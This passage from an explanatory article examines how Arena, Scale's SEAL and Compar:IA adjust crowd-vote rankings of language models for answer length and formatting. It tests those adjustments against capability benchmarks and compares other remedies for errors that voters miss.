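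| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. Its weight is 0.249, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its equally strong rival wins about 56% of the time. The same difference in any other feature gives a win rate below 51%. The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the formula includes length, probably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

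The adjustment moved small models with elaborate answers down and Claude models up:

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its table shows the model in the same place in the overall ranking. A model's rank also depends on which features the adjustment covers. Claude 3 Opus rose to 14th place with an adjustment for length alone, to 8th with one for formatting alone, and to 10th with both.

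Other leaderboards have adopted the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. On that site, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. After the adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. Most of the prompts were general conversation, and 12.4% were about coding.

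Arena still used style control in 2026. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, but its data release has only one version of the web programming ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has defaulted to the version without style control since August 2025 because style seemed to affect search votes differently. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct two other biases. In comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat, voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat.

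### A check against other benchmarks

These changes in rank show that style control affects the ranking, but not that it improves it. To test whether it does, Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings from the French site Compar:IA with benchmarks that don't use votes. They used the same 127,092 votes to rank 116 models in three ways: without adjustment, adjusted for formatting, and adjusted for formatting, length and language.

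With the full adjustment, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, so it would beat an otherwise equal answer 52.6% of the time. The increase in odds was 8.3% for length and 16.8% for a measure of varied vocabulary. Thirty-six of the 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking.

The researchers then calculated how closely each ranking matched the benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broad measure of ability, and the other three benchmarks below test math or code:

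| Benchmark | Models | No adjustment | Formatting | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the match with all seven benchmarks in the study, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. None of these differences is statistically significant, and about ten models are too few for a firm conclusion about math or code. Still, the match should have improved if style control mainly removed a distortion.

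The largest changes that style control makes to rankings remain untested. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but neither model was among the 38 compared with the Epoch index.

The study also estimated the effect of formatting for different kinds of request. In 9,749 votes on code, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 28.1% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more code blocks with 13.1% higher odds. In 1,472 votes on math, no feature had an effect clearly different from zero, but the sample was small. The researchers sorted the requests by keywords and had not tested how accurate this was. The features are also harder to measure in code. Their listed pattern for headers, a line that starts with a #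 sign and a space, also matches unindented Python comments, so some of what was counted as headers in code may be comments.

### How the adjustment can remove real quality

The weight for length reflects every reason that longer answers win, which may include correctness. Suppose voters care only about correctness, always recognize it, and choose at random when both answers are correct or both are incorrect. If answers one standard deviation longer are correct 12 percentage points more often, they win 56% of the time, which produces a weight about as large as the one LMSYS found. The adjustment would then remove credit that models earned by being correct, even though no voter cared about length.

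LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The four-step notebook answer is wrong, but on a harder problem a model may well avoid a mistake by working in four steps instead of two.

Scale AI found that voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. But versions of Claude that reason first also beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, so the adjustment probably removed part of the benefit of reasoning.

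On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting also had higher unadjusted scores (correlation 0.60), so adjusting for formatting may remove some of the effect of quality there too. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings without presenting either as the true one, because the gap between them shows how much a model's position depends on its style.

### Why it cannot repair missed errors

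Even a perfect adjustment for style would understate the terse model's lead. If both models' answers looked equally good, voters would split evenly on matched pairs, and the terse model would win 52.4% of the votes, putting it 17 points ahead instead of 26 behind. If voters also noticed every error, it would win 55% and be 35 points ahead. Style control cannot recover the other 18 points, because nothing in a vote for a wrong answer shows that the voter missed an error.

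In the extreme case, voters can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones at all. A perfect adjustment for presentation would then leave the two models tied, whether the terse one was right 80% or 99% of the time.

The method also adjusts only for features that a program can count. The "Check:" line in the €57 notebook answer contains no header, list or bold text, so it would affect only length among the four standard features. None of the four would capture a confident tone. In a later post, Arena described an adjustment for sentiment and again warned that positive wording and good answers may occur together.

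### Other remedies compared

Most of the alternatives change how people vote instead of correcting the votes afterward. They address different problems:

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions on correctness and preference | Uncertainty about whether raters missed or forgave an error | Missed errors |
| Instructions to put correctness first | Forgiven errors | Missed errors |
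| Expert raters | Errors that take knowledge to recognize | Preferences for style in matched pairs |
| More time | Errors missed in haste | Errors raters can't recognize |
| Running the code | Failures visible on screen | Failures on inputs nobody tries |
| Showing verified results | Most missed errors | Errors the check misses |
| Counting preferences only among correct answers | Votes for answers that fail the check | Errors the check misses |

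For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings of individual answers and preferences between them. Annotators first rated each answer on five qualities, including correctness and helpfulness. They then chose one of six options, ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" with no option for a tie, or said that neither answer was valid. They also explained their choice. These records can show when annotators preferred an answer despite noticing an error in it, but they can't show errors that every annotator missed.

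Neither kind of judgment was clearly better for training reward models. On the math and code part of a benchmark, a reward model trained on the preferences chose the correct answer 97.9% of the time, compared with 95.1% for one trained on the five ratings. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers general conversation and safety, the model trained on ratings did better, 92.4% to 91.5%. A model trained on helpfulness ratings and then on preferences scored 92.7%. All of these reward models started from a language model that was already good at math and programming, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the annotators noticed errors.

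Combining judgments can also hide the one that caught an error. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences of up to five, to reduce the influence of outliers. Suppose four annotators slightly prefer the commented `second_largest`, while the fifth tries [7, 7, 3] and marks the bare version as much better. The procedure keeps three of the four slight preferences and discards the only judgment based on the bug. This filtering raised a measure of agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843, but that increase is not evidence that the annotators were right.

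The annotators also received written guidelines and examples for ranking answers. The study compares only ways of training reward models, so its results don't show how much the guidelines helped. Telling raters to put correctness first would do little for those who already try to but miss errors, like the programmers who compared ChatGPT and Stack Overflow answers in a study by Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues. Wu and Aji's crowd workers missed major errors even when asked only about accuracy.

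The evidence for expert raters is better. Wu and Aji's more educated group penalized major errors in long answers about four times as heavily as the crowd did, although these raters were not experts in the topics. The developers who judged short programs for Liu, Nguyen and colleagues also usually picked the correct one. At that study's cost per pair, judging one pair for each code vote in the Compar:IA study would cost roughly $60,000. Arena's Expert ranking instead selects the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. It does not test the voters, although people who write such prompts may know the subject well.

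Extra time probably helps raters who would otherwise have to rush, but it doesn't ensure a careful check, as the undergraduates who checked arithmetic without a time limit showed. Running the code doesn't ensure one either, since most BigCodeArena sessions are too short for anyone to try unusual inputs.

Showing raters verified results relies least on their skill, and it helped participants in Zhang and colleagues' study tell true texts from fabrications. A leaderboard for code could show voters which tests each program failed. But unit tests can miss a bug, whereas the results shown in that study were always correct.

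A leaderboard could also use the correctness check to decide pairs with only one correct answer, and count votes only when both answers are correct. In the opening example, the terse model would win all 24 pairs in which only it is right and 22.4 of the 56 in which both models are. If the 6 pairs with two wrong answers counted as ties, its total would be 49.4%, and it would still come second. To show that the terse model makes fewer mistakes, the leaderboard would have to report accuracy (80% against 70%) separately from its share of the votes when both models are right (40%). Readers could then choose one model to give a student clear explanations and another to give a program correct numbers.

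Arena has begun to supplement votes with data on what users do. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly by user behavior, such as whether people download the files, express disapproval or ask again. These measures can also be flawed. One score originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that was right the first time got no credit. Arena changed the score in September.

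### What votes capture that tests miss

Two functions can pass the same tests even though only one is easy to maintain, and two correct solutions to the notebook problem can differ in whether a ten-year-old could follow them. Tests can't tell these answers apart unless someone has defined clarity in advance. The person who asked can judge clarity directly, along with any requirements the prompt left unstated. Zhong and colleagues showed with *SWE-IF* that programs can pass their tests while ignoring explicit instructions, such as which kind of loop to use.

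Choosing between two answers also reveals differences that ratings miss. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Some of these preferences may reflect style, but a developer choosing between two equally helpful answers may want to know which style people prefer.

Votes also contain information about ability. Even without adjustment, Compar:IA's ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index and 0.753 with GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Voters who often miss errors can still rank models fairly well, because large differences in ability show up in many ways. However, these correlations cover models of widely varying strength, so they are weak evidence that votes rank close rivals correctly, since a small preference for polish can decide the order there.

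Companies often use votes to compare similar versions of their own models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, they test many versions before release to find the best one. If the versions are equally accurate, *d* is zero in the formula above, and voters' taste in presentation decides which one wins. This is a reasonable way to choose the version that people find clearest, but it is risky if the company has not measured accuracy separately, because a version that makes slightly more mistakes could also win on presentation. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, warn that benchmarks become easier to distort as they grow more important. The prospect of a high rank on Arena gives companies a strong reason to favor whatever wins votes.
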